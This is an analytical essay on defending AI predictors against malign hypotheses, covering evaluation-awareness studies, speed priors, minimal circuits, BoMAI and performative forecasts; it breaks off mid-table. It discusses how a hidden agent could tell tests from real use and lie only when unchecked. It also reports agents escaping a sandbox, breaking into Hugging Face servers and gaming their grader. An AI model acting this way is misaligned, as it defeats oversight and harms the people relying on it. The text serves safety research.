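None of the remedies Taylor considers hides the record, and one gives the predictor more knowledge instead. The agents can infer which records are likely to reach a predictor that people rely on, but Solomonoff's method can't, so Taylor suggests a version that could. It would estimate which of the predictors in the universe that have received this record it might be.

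The agents could respond by building many predictors themselves. They would feed each one a plausible record followed by a message of their own, until most of the predictors with a record like ours were theirs. They could do this on real planets, which Taylor calls "zoos", so excluding simulations wouldn't rule out the copies. Giving more weight to predictors that influence more of the universe might help, but the agents could exploit any mistake in measuring influence, for example by giving their zoos access to a region of space that the measure wrongly counts as important. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure right without already having a reliable predictor. The post's other remedy limits how much computation hypotheses may use but doesn't withhold information from them.

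The conflict between disguise and usefulness is probably worst for a guardrail, because a query about whether releasing an answer would lead to a catastrophe is plainly important. To make a convincing decoy, developers would need similar cases whose outcomes they know. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle will give useful answers about whether a medical treatment works only if, after an erasure, somebody actually tries the treatment. The corresponding test for a guardrail would be to release the dangerous answer and see whether a catastrophe follows. Developers can use past accidents and small harms instead, but an agent planning a large harm may be able to tell the difference.

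## How much withheld context language models recover

The informed accountant was 86 per cent sure that the fund's query was consequential, but that estimate rested on invented figures. Better figures can come from experiments on real language models, which have measured how well the models distinguish a test from ordinary use. This ability, known as evaluation awareness, is close to telling checked queries from consequential ones, because developers check answers in a test and people act on answers in ordinary use.

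### Telling a test from ordinary use

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025 (described in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They asked nine language models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agentic work, where a model carries out a task in several steps.

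Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, which they chose for each model by trying questions on a fifth of the data. A fixed set of questions had understated some scores by up to 0.08. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored highest among their own company's models, so models released since may well do better.

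A little algebra turns these scores into a lower bound on the total variation distance between tests and real use:

$$d_{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2\,(1 - \text{AUROC})}$$

For an AUROC of 0.89, the distance is at least 0.53. This bound describes the transcripts, not only the model that read them, so an agent inside a hypothesis could also use the clues in the text if it were as perceptive as Claude Opus 4.6. But these experiments measured what a whole network recognises, and none showed an agent inside a hypothesis acting on that knowledge.

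To see what such an agent could gain, suppose that it lies only on the queries that look least like tests, and accepts one lie per 100 checked queries. That costs its hypothesis 6.6 bits, as before. Suppose also that the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. (Real scores are coarser than this, so the last column is only illustrative arithmetic.)

| AUROC | Where researchers measured it | Share of consequential queries on which the agent could lie |
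|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% |
| 0.83 | Best overall score in 2025 | 16% |
| 0.89 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% |
| 0.95 | Best score on agentic work in 2025 | 50% |

If the agent recognises each occasion independently, a plan that needs ten lies in a row would succeed about three times in a million at 28 per cent and about once in a thousand at 50 per cent. The fund has less protection, because a single lie about the purchase is enough.

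A model can recognise many tests and still give an agent little help. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a finding that internal signs of recognising a test appeared in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. An agent that lied whenever these signs were absent would lie in nearly every real conversation. But it would also lie on 74 of every 100 test problems and lose about 490 bits, so it needs a clue that almost never appears in a test.

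Most existing tests would make poor decoys. On a range of standard tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the answer that meant "test" more than 83 per cent of the time on average. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from GDPval, a set of economically valuable real-world tasks. It usually identified them as a test when asked where they came from, but when asked about the motive behind the same requests, it almost never answered that somebody wanted to measure its performance. Models may therefore recognize the origin of a realistic task from its format without inferring its purpose.

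The style of the existing replies is a further difficulty with decoys made from old conversations. All the models that Li and colleagues compared rated real conversations as more natural if a Claude model had written the assistant's side. The writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores. Williams and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that developers could build realistic tests by having another model rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues rewrote up to nine of the final messages, and the original writer still affected the scores.

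All these scores come from asking the model directly, which tells it what to look for. Li and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, and nobody has tested whether they do.

### Recognition that does not reach the text

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), examines how models come to suspect, unprompted, that they are being tested. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version of each request mentioned a plausible website or organisation, and the other an obviously fictitious one. Three open models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and another language model searched that reasoning for signs that the three models suspected a test. It found such signs for 12 to 23 per cent of held-out requests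 from this set, and for 7 to 23 per cent of requests from HarmBench, an established set of harmful requests.

The models did not distinguish the two versions very well. Between 36 and 47 per cent of the passages expressing suspicion of a test came from the realistic versions. Both versions were tests, so the experiment shows how readily the models suspect a test, not how accurately they recognise one.

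Abdelnabi and Salem then identified a direction in each model's internal states that separated suspicious passages from the rest with 93 to 95 per cent accuracy. They could make a model mention tests more or less often by editing its weights along that direction. On HarmBench, they reduced the rate of these mentions to zero in all three models and raised it as high as 64 per cent in one. The edits also affected what the models did. Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks in realistic settings when its suspicion was suppressed, but in openly hypothetical settings, stronger suspicion led to more harmful tasks.

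This is evidence that recognising a test can change an answer, which a malign hypothesis requires. But the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the setting. An agent using its knowledge to pursue a single goal would probably change its answers more consistently.

A model may also represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the model's internal states gave them a direction, which they used to separate 100 real chats from 100 prompts in a test of honesty. At the best layer of each network, the AUROC was above 0.7. (Real chats and honesty tests also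 differ in subject and style, which may account for part of this.)

The models' answers rarely showed awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to prompts from the honesty test. Even the model that showed awareness most often did so in only 6.1 per cent of its answers, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous. A strong internal signal on a given prompt also did little to predict that the answer would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for a random direction.

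That gap matters for the Scientist AI. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer writes out the statements an answer relies on, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Bengio and colleagues expect that people will be able to find a hidden agent in these statements if it is part of the explanation and the model can put this into words. They accept that beliefs the model cannot put into words might escape the check. Heidari and colleagues' results are a reason to take that exception seriously, although nobody had trained their six models to write out reasoning that the answer had to depend on.

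Avoiding reinforcement learning would probably not remove the signal. Heidari and colleagues compared versions of the Olmo models from several stages of training and found that the distinction was already present after the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. Later training strengthened it. A predictor trained only on fixed data could therefore acquire it too.

Later training can also make models mention tests more often. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that when OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained models against scheming, the observed covert behaviour decreased but the models' situational awareness increased. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

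### Telling training from use

Disguising the query is not enough if the network itself runs differently in training and in use. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network during training to make what it learns more robust, and developers normally disable it when people use the model. A model that could detect dropout could tell training from use whatever the query looked like.

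In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open models could detect disturbances to their own internal processing. They showed a model two sentences, disturbed its processing of one with either dropout or random noise, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time, and most were always right. At many of these strengths, the models could still answer simple questions about the sentences, so they weren't picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

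Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, got steadily better at telling dropout from noise as both disturbances grew stronger. Fornasiere and colleagues checked whether the disturbances simply pushed these two models towards one word or the other by trying 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". None produced the same pattern, though "masking" and "jitter", near-synonyms of the correct terms, did.

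According to their developers' technical reports, none of the eight models was trained with dropout or noise. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore suggest only that a model might detect training this way, and Bengio and colleagues cite the work with the same caution. Many recent models don't use dropout, though some large ones still do. Developers could remove this signal by running the network the same way in training and in use. The signal also requires a real network, because a Bayesian posterior has no internal processing to disturb. An agent in a hypothesis would get the signal only if the network that approximates the posterior somehow passed it on.

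Some evidence suggests that the newest models can distinguish training from use by other means. Fornasiere and colleagues quote a June 2026 document in which Anthropic reported that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". In September, Anthropic described most of one model's long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning as "grader aware".

An incident at OpenAI shows a system acting on this kind of knowledge. During a cybersecurity test, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They knew their behaviour would be scored, and as they escaped and broke in, they reasoned about how to satisfy the test's grader and tried to influence the score. However, OpenAI had set these agents to work on a task, and they were not agents inside a predictor's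 hypothesis.

### Facts scattered through the training text

A model that recognises a test must have learned what tests are like. Developers might hope to prevent this by deleting the relevant documents, as the fund's developers might delete everything about predictors. Whether this works depends partly on how well a model can reconstruct a missing fact from what remains.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version of the problem in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned language models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One document might state that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to an English question about the weather. To answer in German, the models had to combine two facts that were not in the prompt.

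Repeating the same descriptions left accuracy close to zero. When Berglund and colleagues rewrote each description in 300 different ways, the models succeeded if the question named the chatbot, and partly succeeded if it named only the company. Larger models did better. For the fund, this suggests a fact that remains in a few identical copies might do little harm, but a widely discussed one would be hard to keep from a model.

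Berglund and colleagues add that knowing the facts is not enough for situational awareness. In their example, the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. The accountant likewise has to realize that what he knows about predictors might apply to him before he can use it.

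The chatbot experiment stated every necessary fact in words, but Treutlein and colleagues left the key facts unstated in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between five unnamed places and well-known cities. One of the places, "City 50337", was Paris, but no statement said so, and the known city in each statement was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed place. When asked to name the places, the model gave the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical food of the place, which required working out the country first.

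In another task, the models saw only single tosses of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. For 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin the model had seen from the probabilities it later gave to the two biases. The market prices that might reveal the existence of deleted predictors would be similar evidence, since each price would be almost uninformative and the pattern would be visible only across many.

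Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could do this in areas that matter for safety. The models were unreliable on complicated tasks, and the training sets contained only clues, whereas ordinary text scatters clues among irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and today's models are far more capable than either. Both studies added clues to a finished model rather than deleting anything from its original training data, so they show that models can make inferences from scattered text, but not how thorough a deletion would have to be.

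More recent experiments suggest that a model can pick up a whole setting from a narrow clue. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several, including one in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the nineteenth century. The model then behaved as if it belonged to that century in other ways too. If a few bird names can suggest a date, the fund can't count on hiding the date of its query by deleting the line that states it. The company's debts, its lenders and the accounting rules it follows could all point to the year.

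Berglund and colleagues also found that when two sources gave conflicting descriptions of the chatbots, models learned to favour the more reliable one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets results like this as inference to an explanation. The model sees that a source's statements fit the other data, so it accepts more of that source's claims. This is usually a sensible way to learn, but it is also how the informed accountant gains trust on the five-year question.

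A query can put the knowledge back even after a thorough deletion. The dropout experiments give a small example. Most of the eight models could not reliably tell dropout from noise at first, but several learned to do so from a few labelled examples in the prompt. The fund could similarly undo its developers' work by explaining in the query what a predictor is and why the trustees want a forecast.

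## Limiting what hypotheses can know compared with limiting what they can compute

If agents can piece together facts that developers tried to delete, developers might do better to limit the hypotheses. An expressivity restriction narrows the range of hypotheses, in the hope that none left contains a dangerous agent, without changing the data or the query. The length-based prior is a mild version, since it allows every hypothesis but gives long ones little weight. Stricter versions also penalise running time, or keep only the smallest circuit that does the task, where a circuit is a fixed network of simple logical operations that turns an input into an answer. Under such a limit, the informed accountant's hypothesis would have no influence if it were too long or too slow, even if he knew exactly what the fund was about to buy.

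### The smallest circuit that does the task

Christiano blamed the trouble with the universal prior on "too much compute", and in *Open question* (2018) he asked whether selecting purely for efficiency would remove it. He suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts a person's behaviour to a given accuracy would not be a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because this suits its own goals. His reasoning was that a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and during training the answer is always yes. A circuit that predicted well without this reasoning would be smaller, and it could never decide to stop. He couldn't prove this, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. A daemon's scheming could also be so entangled with the useful calculation, or even encrypted, that no efficient method could separate them, so a proof can't work by showing how to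 build the smaller circuit. He thought the question mattered mostly for the ideas it might produce, because nearly all real learning methods also favour simplicity.

Evan Hubinger, first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive if two assumptions hold. The first is that for some family of tasks, such as classifying images from labelled examples, the fastest method is to search for a good program and then run it. The second is that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive program. Hubinger combines the whole family into one large task. The smallest circuit for that task has to contain the same search, so on the bad task it finds and runs the deceptive program. The argument works because the fastest search doesn't find the fastest program. It probably finds programs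 that are easy to specify, which brings back the preference for simplicity that caused the original problem.

Critics doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning to recognise images because nobody can write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if someone had it. In the extreme case, the circuit could look up every answer in a giant table. Hubinger replied that a table grows with every new problem while a learning algorithm doesn't, so with enough problems the algorithm would be smaller. This answers the objection about tables, but the circuit could instead be full of good shortcuts, and nobody has shown that learning does better than those. Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on whether the two assumptions are true.

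For a predictor of people, a smaller example in the comments on Christiano's question may matter more. A circuit has to predict what a man will say after thinking for $n$ steps, where $n$ varies from question to question. The obvious circuit simulates him step by step and has a switch that reads his answer after step $n$. A circuit without the switch is smaller, but it always reads his final answer. It still predicts correctly in training if he never changes his answer after step $n$ on anything that might be a training question. On other questions he can use the extra steps as he likes. Christiano's shortcut isn't available here, since the circuit has to predict the man's reasoning itself. But the trick fails if he can't tell which questions come from training, and an information restriction is meant to keep that information from him.

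### What a hidden goal adds to a hypothesis

For the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues rely on a penalty for length and don't require the smallest hypothesis. Their world model is a collection of causes and effects, each with only a few direct connections. To hide an agent there, a theory would need extra instructions in those connections, which would incur the length penalty described earlier, a factor of 1,024 for ten bits. They add a second penalty, because the network that estimates what each theory predicts is always short of capacity. If it must also work out a long plan for a takeover, its predictions get worse elsewhere, and the theory loses likelihood as well as prior weight.

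The loss of accuracy could easily become the larger of the two penalties, because it recurs. Suppose planning makes a theory lose 0.05 bits on each checked query. The total loss would equal the ten-bit penalty after 200 queries and reach 50 bits after 1,000.

A commenter had made a similar case about length in a discussion of Christiano's argument. A manipulative program has to print a million correct bits about our world before it starts manipulating, while an honest program prints the same bits and continues honestly. Both must contain enough about our world to get those bits right, so the commenter concluded that the manipulative program must be longer. A reply compared this to claiming that the shortest program for simulating the universe must be longer than the shortest one for simulating the Earth in 1997, because the universe includes the Earth in 1997. A short program can produce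 a great deal that isn't written in its text. The manipulative program only has to run a simple universe and read out one location at regular intervals, and the inhabitants of that universe control what appears there. After rereading Christiano's post, the commenter no longer saw an obvious flaw in it.

The dishonest accountant made the hypothesis longer but made up for it by improving the forecasts, so which side is right depends on whether predicting the data requires the agent's goal. If a hypothesis merely adds an agent who wants the sale to go through to a theory of how the company earns its money, the goal isn't required and the ten-bit argument holds. But if the accountant in the data owns shares and really does want to sell, a hypothesis has to include that wish to predict his cheerful letters to lenders, so the goal adds no length beyond what prediction already requires.

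With an agent of this sort, the hypothesis that gives honest answers may be the longer one. The accountant has been right about every past quarter that the fund checked, so one hypothesis equates the truth with what he says. A longer hypothesis does the same except when he stands to gain from the answer. Suppose the exception adds ten bits. Only a checked query on which he stood to gain and lied could offset that penalty. If the fund never makes such a query, the longer hypothesis keeps about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight, so the length penalty favors the hypothesis that can mislead the fund. The problem is probably smaller for a predictor with broad data. Court records and newspapers contain many examples of interested parties lying, so such a predictor is likely to have a general rule about them, and applying it to one more accountant adds very few bits.

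### What it costs to work out one's situation

A goal is useless to an agent that has no time to act on it. Since the universal prior ignores running time, it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior that takes computing effort into account. In a simple version of the idea, a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps gets a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}/t$. Its total cost in bits is then

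$$\ell + \log_2 t,$$

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. This makes it expensive to simulate a universe but very cheap to think for a moment, as some invented figures show.

| What the hypothesis has to do | Running time compared with an honest rival | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Let the accountant wonder briefly who is asking | 1.1 times | 0.14 |
| Let him think about that for as long as about the question itself | 2 times | 1 |
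| Let him work through a thousand possible askers in equal detail | 1,000 times | 10 |
| Simulate a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours | $10^{40}$ times | 133 |

By Xu's figures, the inhabitants of another universe gained up to 40 bits by concentrating on important decisions. A penalty on running time would cancel that advantage if their program ran a trillion times slower than a quick approximate model of the same data, which seems almost certain. The same penalty would hardly affect the informed accountant, because his hypothesis already models an educated man reading a question, and noticing a five-year horizon and a date just before the trustees meet takes him little extra computation.

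The hoped-for asymmetry, which Hubinger described in 2019, is that a deceptive program must spend time checking whether training is over and an honest one doesn't have to. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) builds on this by penalising the computation that a program uses during training. But in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger points out that an agent with a memory can work out once that predicting well is in its interest, store that conclusion, and look it up afterwards. Storing conclusions makes the program longer, so the agent partly swaps a time penalty for a length penalty. It can't store whether the present query matters, because that changes every time. But the accountant's check is short, and most of what it needs is general knowledge that his hypothesis contains anyway.

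A running-time penalty of this kind also stays the same while evidence accumulates. A program that takes twice as long is penalized one bit, and if the extra computation improves its predictions by 0.01 bits per observation, the improvement offsets the penalty after 100 observations. The penalty therefore can't keep out an agent whose reasoning improves the forecasts, and can only affect the choice between hypotheses that predict about equally well.

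Michael Cohen accepted this narrower role when he defended an early version of a design of his own online. He didn't need speed to outweigh accuracy, only to outweigh any advantage that a malign hypothesis had in simplicity. He argued that a general reasoner is always slower than a program built for one job, because a civilisation that wants to forecast something must run its method inside its own simulated world. Critics saw two ways round this:

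- The agents might reach the underlying machine directly, as a hacker exploits a bug, and their method would then run as fast as any other. Both sides agreed that only some machines would allow this.
- An agent that has worked out the laws of physics can design a fast approximation. Written out in full, the approximation is long and gets little weight. Described as "whatever this agent's research leads to", it is short.

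The critics conceded that a penalty on computation probably excludes alien civilisations, but they doubted that it excludes a simple artificial scientist written directly as a program. Neither side had a proof. Cohen was 97 per cent confident that running a method inside a simulated world would at least double its running time, but under the simple formula above, a doubling adds only one bit to the penalty. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* says that many arguments about such priors lack formal proofs, and that it isn't clear how well they apply to neural networks.

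The Scientist AI has no explicit running-time penalty, but Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to have the same effect. If a theory takes a lot of computation, the network can't work out its predictions accurately, and so underestimates how well the theory fits the data. The network would therefore favour the approximations of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics for a large molecule, and biology over both for a living thing. A theory that requires the network to follow a civilisation's plots would do even worse. But this protection weakens as computing power grows, because the main promise of the design is that more computing power brings it closer to the exact posterior. In the limit, only the length penalty remains.

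### The two defences side by side

| | Withholding information | Penalising length | Limiting running time or circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on human data | Whatever the missing names, dates and background would have explained | Little, unless a ceiling on length excludes people altogether | Probably little for ordinary behaviour, more in unfamiliar conditions |
| Agents stopped | Those who depend on the data and the query | Those who explain nothing in the data | Those who must simulate worlds or plan at length |
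| Agents missed | Those who can compute what the fund hides | Those whom the data require | Those who recognise the occasion at a glance |
| Dependence on secrecy | Complete | None | None |
| Ease of verification | Poor | Good for a written theory, poor for a network | Good for a limit on steps, very poor for the smallest circuit |
| As the predictor grows more capable | Agents infer more from the same clues | The penalty stays the same, but more hypotheses with agents earn their length | The limit holds only if developers don't raise it |

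Hubinger gives a reason to think that limiting running time would make predictions of people only slightly less accurate. The brain stores a great deal but takes each step slowly, so it relies more on what it has learned than on long calculations. A prior that favours fast programs should therefore work better for predicting people than for predicting physics, where the basic equations are short but take enormous computation to solve.

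The losses are more likely when conditions change. In Hubinger's example, a predictor watches balls bouncing in a box, and during training nearly all collisions happen between neighbours. The fastest program checks only neighbours, so it fails when the balls begin to mix, while the simplest program checks every pair and keeps working. For the fund, a fast hypothesis might track only the company's own lenders, which would work well until there was a banking crisis. More varied training data would help only if it included some crises.

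Choosing the smallest network that fits the data may hurt performance more. As developers make a network larger, its performance on new data often improves, gets worse around the size at which it can just barely fit the training data, and then improves again. The smallest network that fits is therefore close to the worst choice. Limiting depth, the number of steps a network performs in sequence, seems to hurt performance less, because networks with very different ratios of depth to width perform about equally well. It is also more useful, since depth determines how long a chain of reasoning an agent can finish before the network answers. However, written reasoning removes that limit, and Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to spend extra time writing explanations when a query is hard.

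Developers can verify a limit on steps by counting them, without knowing anything about the agents inside, but they can't verify secrecy this way. The tests on language models show only how much particular models recognised in a text, and a better reader might find more. A limit on steps also works even if it is public. If the fund published its limit, the accountant would have no more time than before, but publishing its decoy queries would make them useless.

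The more elegant restrictions are harder to check. There is strong evidence that finding the smallest circuit for a task is intractable, so developers could rarely be sure they had found it. Filan, Leike and Hutter proved in *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors* that their variant of the speed prior can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This is a broad class, but computing the prior takes doubly exponential time, which is impractical for all but tiny inputs. Developers would have to use an approximation and show that it gave the same protection.

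Someone must also choose how strict the limit should be. Cohen suggested starting with a very tight limit and loosening it until the predictor became useful. A critic replied that nobody knows how far it can safely be loosened, or whether any setting would make the predictor both safe and capable enough to be useful, and that trial and error would be dangerous. Circuit size has no such setting to adjust, as Hubinger notes, but nobody knows whether it strikes the right balance between speed and simplicity. He thinks favouring speed would probably make systems safer overall but might also make them less competitive. If it did, developers would be under pressure to relax the limit just as their predictors became capable enough to need it.

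### Using both defences together

A running-time limit is most useful against agents that withholding information can't stop. The inhabitants of another universe can simulate the trustees' meeting, but they need an immense amount of computing to do so. If the limit excludes them, information restriction is needed only against the accountant, who uses almost no computing and knows only what he can learn from the data and the query. But a hypothesis may fit within the limit if it contains an agent who reasons about such inhabitants in general terms, without simulating them.

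The limit on computation can also make partial secrecy more effective. If the fund deletes the date, the accountant may still work out the year from the company's lenders and the accounting rules it follows, but this takes longer than reading it. If an honest hypothesis also needs the year, it has to do the same extra work, and the fund gains nothing. The fund gains when the accountant has to work out something that an honest forecast doesn't need, such as who is asking and what they intend to do.

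*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a design built around this sort of wasted effort. Its idealised system, BoMAI, seeks rewards, so it is more dangerous to begin with than a predictor. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI therefore cannot affect the outside world in time to change the rewards it is trying to maximise.

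Sealing the room isn't enough, because BoMAI acts on its most probable hypothesis, and that hypothesis might wrongly model the rewards as depending on events outside. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise hypotheses for the memory they use. An accurate hypothesis has to model the room. One that also models BoMAI affecting its rewards through the outside world needs more memory, which doesn't make it more accurate because the room is sealed.

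*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, assumes that such hypotheses need more memory. It proves that as the penalty grows, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually settles for good on hypotheses that give the outside world no such role. The evidence for the assumption is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated test environments, those for larger environments used more memory. BoMAI could also take a long time to settle. In the online discussion of the design, a commenter worried that agents inside a hypothesis might cause trouble before then. Another participant replied that they could do so only a finite number of times, because each attempt would reduce their hypothesis's weight. This limit would not protect the pension fund, which a single attempt would be enough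 to ruin.

BoMAI's room confines the system's influence but doesn't hide the world from its hypotheses, so it differs from the secrecy the fund has tried. The fund could still borrow the principle by choosing checked queries whose answers don't depend on who is asking, such as the past results of companies in which it has no stake. On those queries, modelling the fund would burden a hypothesis without improving its answers. The five-year question is different because a purchase by the fund could decide whether the company survives, so a good forecast has to model the fund and what it is likely to do.

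## Defences that leave hypotheses aware of their situation

If the fund's purchase can decide whether the company survives, so can the forecast that leads to the purchase. A guardrail that judges whether one of its own answers would cause harm always faces this problem. It can't estimate an answer's effects unless its hypotheses include the people who will read the answer and how they will react, which is what secrecy would hide. A defence for such a guardrail has to work even if every agent in every hypothesis knows what the predictor is for.

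### Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if releasing it changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a newspaper prints a predictor's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the printed figure is below 20 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it is 20 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their savings and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent are therefore both correct if printed. A forecast of 50 per cent is wrong, because printing it starts the run and raises the chance of failure to 99 per cent.

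Accuracy gives no reason to prefer 5 per cent to 99 per cent. An agent who has bet against the bank can answer 99 per cent, and his hypothesis loses no weight when the bank fails. The earlier calculations of how much weight a hypothesis loses when its agent lies assumed that the truth would eventually contradict the lie, but here the answer causes the failure it predicts.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent forecast as

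$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\bigr).$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's probability for $y$ in context $x$, $\widetilde{Q}$ is the answer the system releases, and "do" means that somebody sets that answer from outside. Setting an answer differs from observing one. If we see that a careful predictor printed 99 per cent, we may infer that the bank's books were already bad. We can't infer anything about the books from a figure we set ourselves, though it still affects what depositors do next.

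The bank example has two consistent forecasts, but some other cases have none. Suppose a forecast of 20 per cent or more prompted a rescue that cut the risk to 1 per cent, while a lower forecast left it at 30 per cent. Every forecast would then be wrong, and the least inaccurate would be just under 20 per cent.

In the 2026 design, a scaffold of ordinary program code around the predictor chooses between consistent forecasts. It must use written criteria that people can audit. If it preferred the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, for example, it would print 5 per cent. The guardrail would also count against printing 99 per cent. If the bank's risk of failure is 5 per cent when the newspaper prints nothing, printing 99 per cent moves the odds from 1:19 to 99:1, raising their natural logarithm by about 7.5. Both safeguards depend on honest estimates of harm.

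### From ignorance to disinterest

In their 2025 plan for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues dealt with performative prediction, such as an election forecast that changes the result, mostly by leaving the AI out of its own predictions. The AI would have no built-in situational awareness, and it could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no effect. They also suggested using another instance of the AI as a guardrail, to withhold answers that would influence the world in unethical ways. That second instance would need to account for the influence that the first one was supposed to ignore.

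The 2026 predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers. It is supposed to be safe because it has no preference about those effects, which is why Bengio and colleagues call it disinterested. This defence tries to ensure that training never gives the predictor such a preference. It leaves in place one of the six conditions for misleading a predictor, the agent's knowledge of its situation.

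Training on a fixed dataset is part of this defence. Developers must also avoid choosing between saved versions of the network by how accurate their forecasts were after release. In the bank example, one version might print a 5 per cent chance of a run and another 99 per cent. Both forecasts are correct once published, but the second makes the outcome more predictable, so its average error on the usual logarithmic score is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.29 for the first. A developer who kept the version that scored better in use would therefore keep the one that starts bank runs, even though nobody wanted a run.

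Consequence invariance makes the rule precise. Take a set of futures that share the same past and that the prior treats alike, and relabel them in a way that leaves all the prior probabilities unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the futures makes no difference except to relabel the result:

$$T(\sigma A \to \sigma B) = T(A \to B).$$

Here $T(A \to B)$ is the probability that one step of training turns predictor $A$ into predictor $B$, and $\sigma A$ is predictor $A$ with the futures relabelled. A process that rewarded predictors for bringing about one particular future would fail the test, because after the relabelling it would reward a different one.

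Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up equals the released forecast, provided the forecast is between a quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number without making a mistake. If a predictor treats up and down symmetrically, it must match any upward push at +3 with an equal downward push at −3. It therefore can't drive the number towards +5 from every starting point, but it can still drive it towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's queries can express, which the paper does not analyse.

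### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Even a disinterested training process could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. They sort predictors into bands by training loss, which measures their distance from the exact posterior, and prove that at every step of training

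$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors within a band. The bound holds because the average share across bands can't exceed the largest share in any one band, whichever bands training ends up in.

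| $R_{\text{shell}}$ | $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
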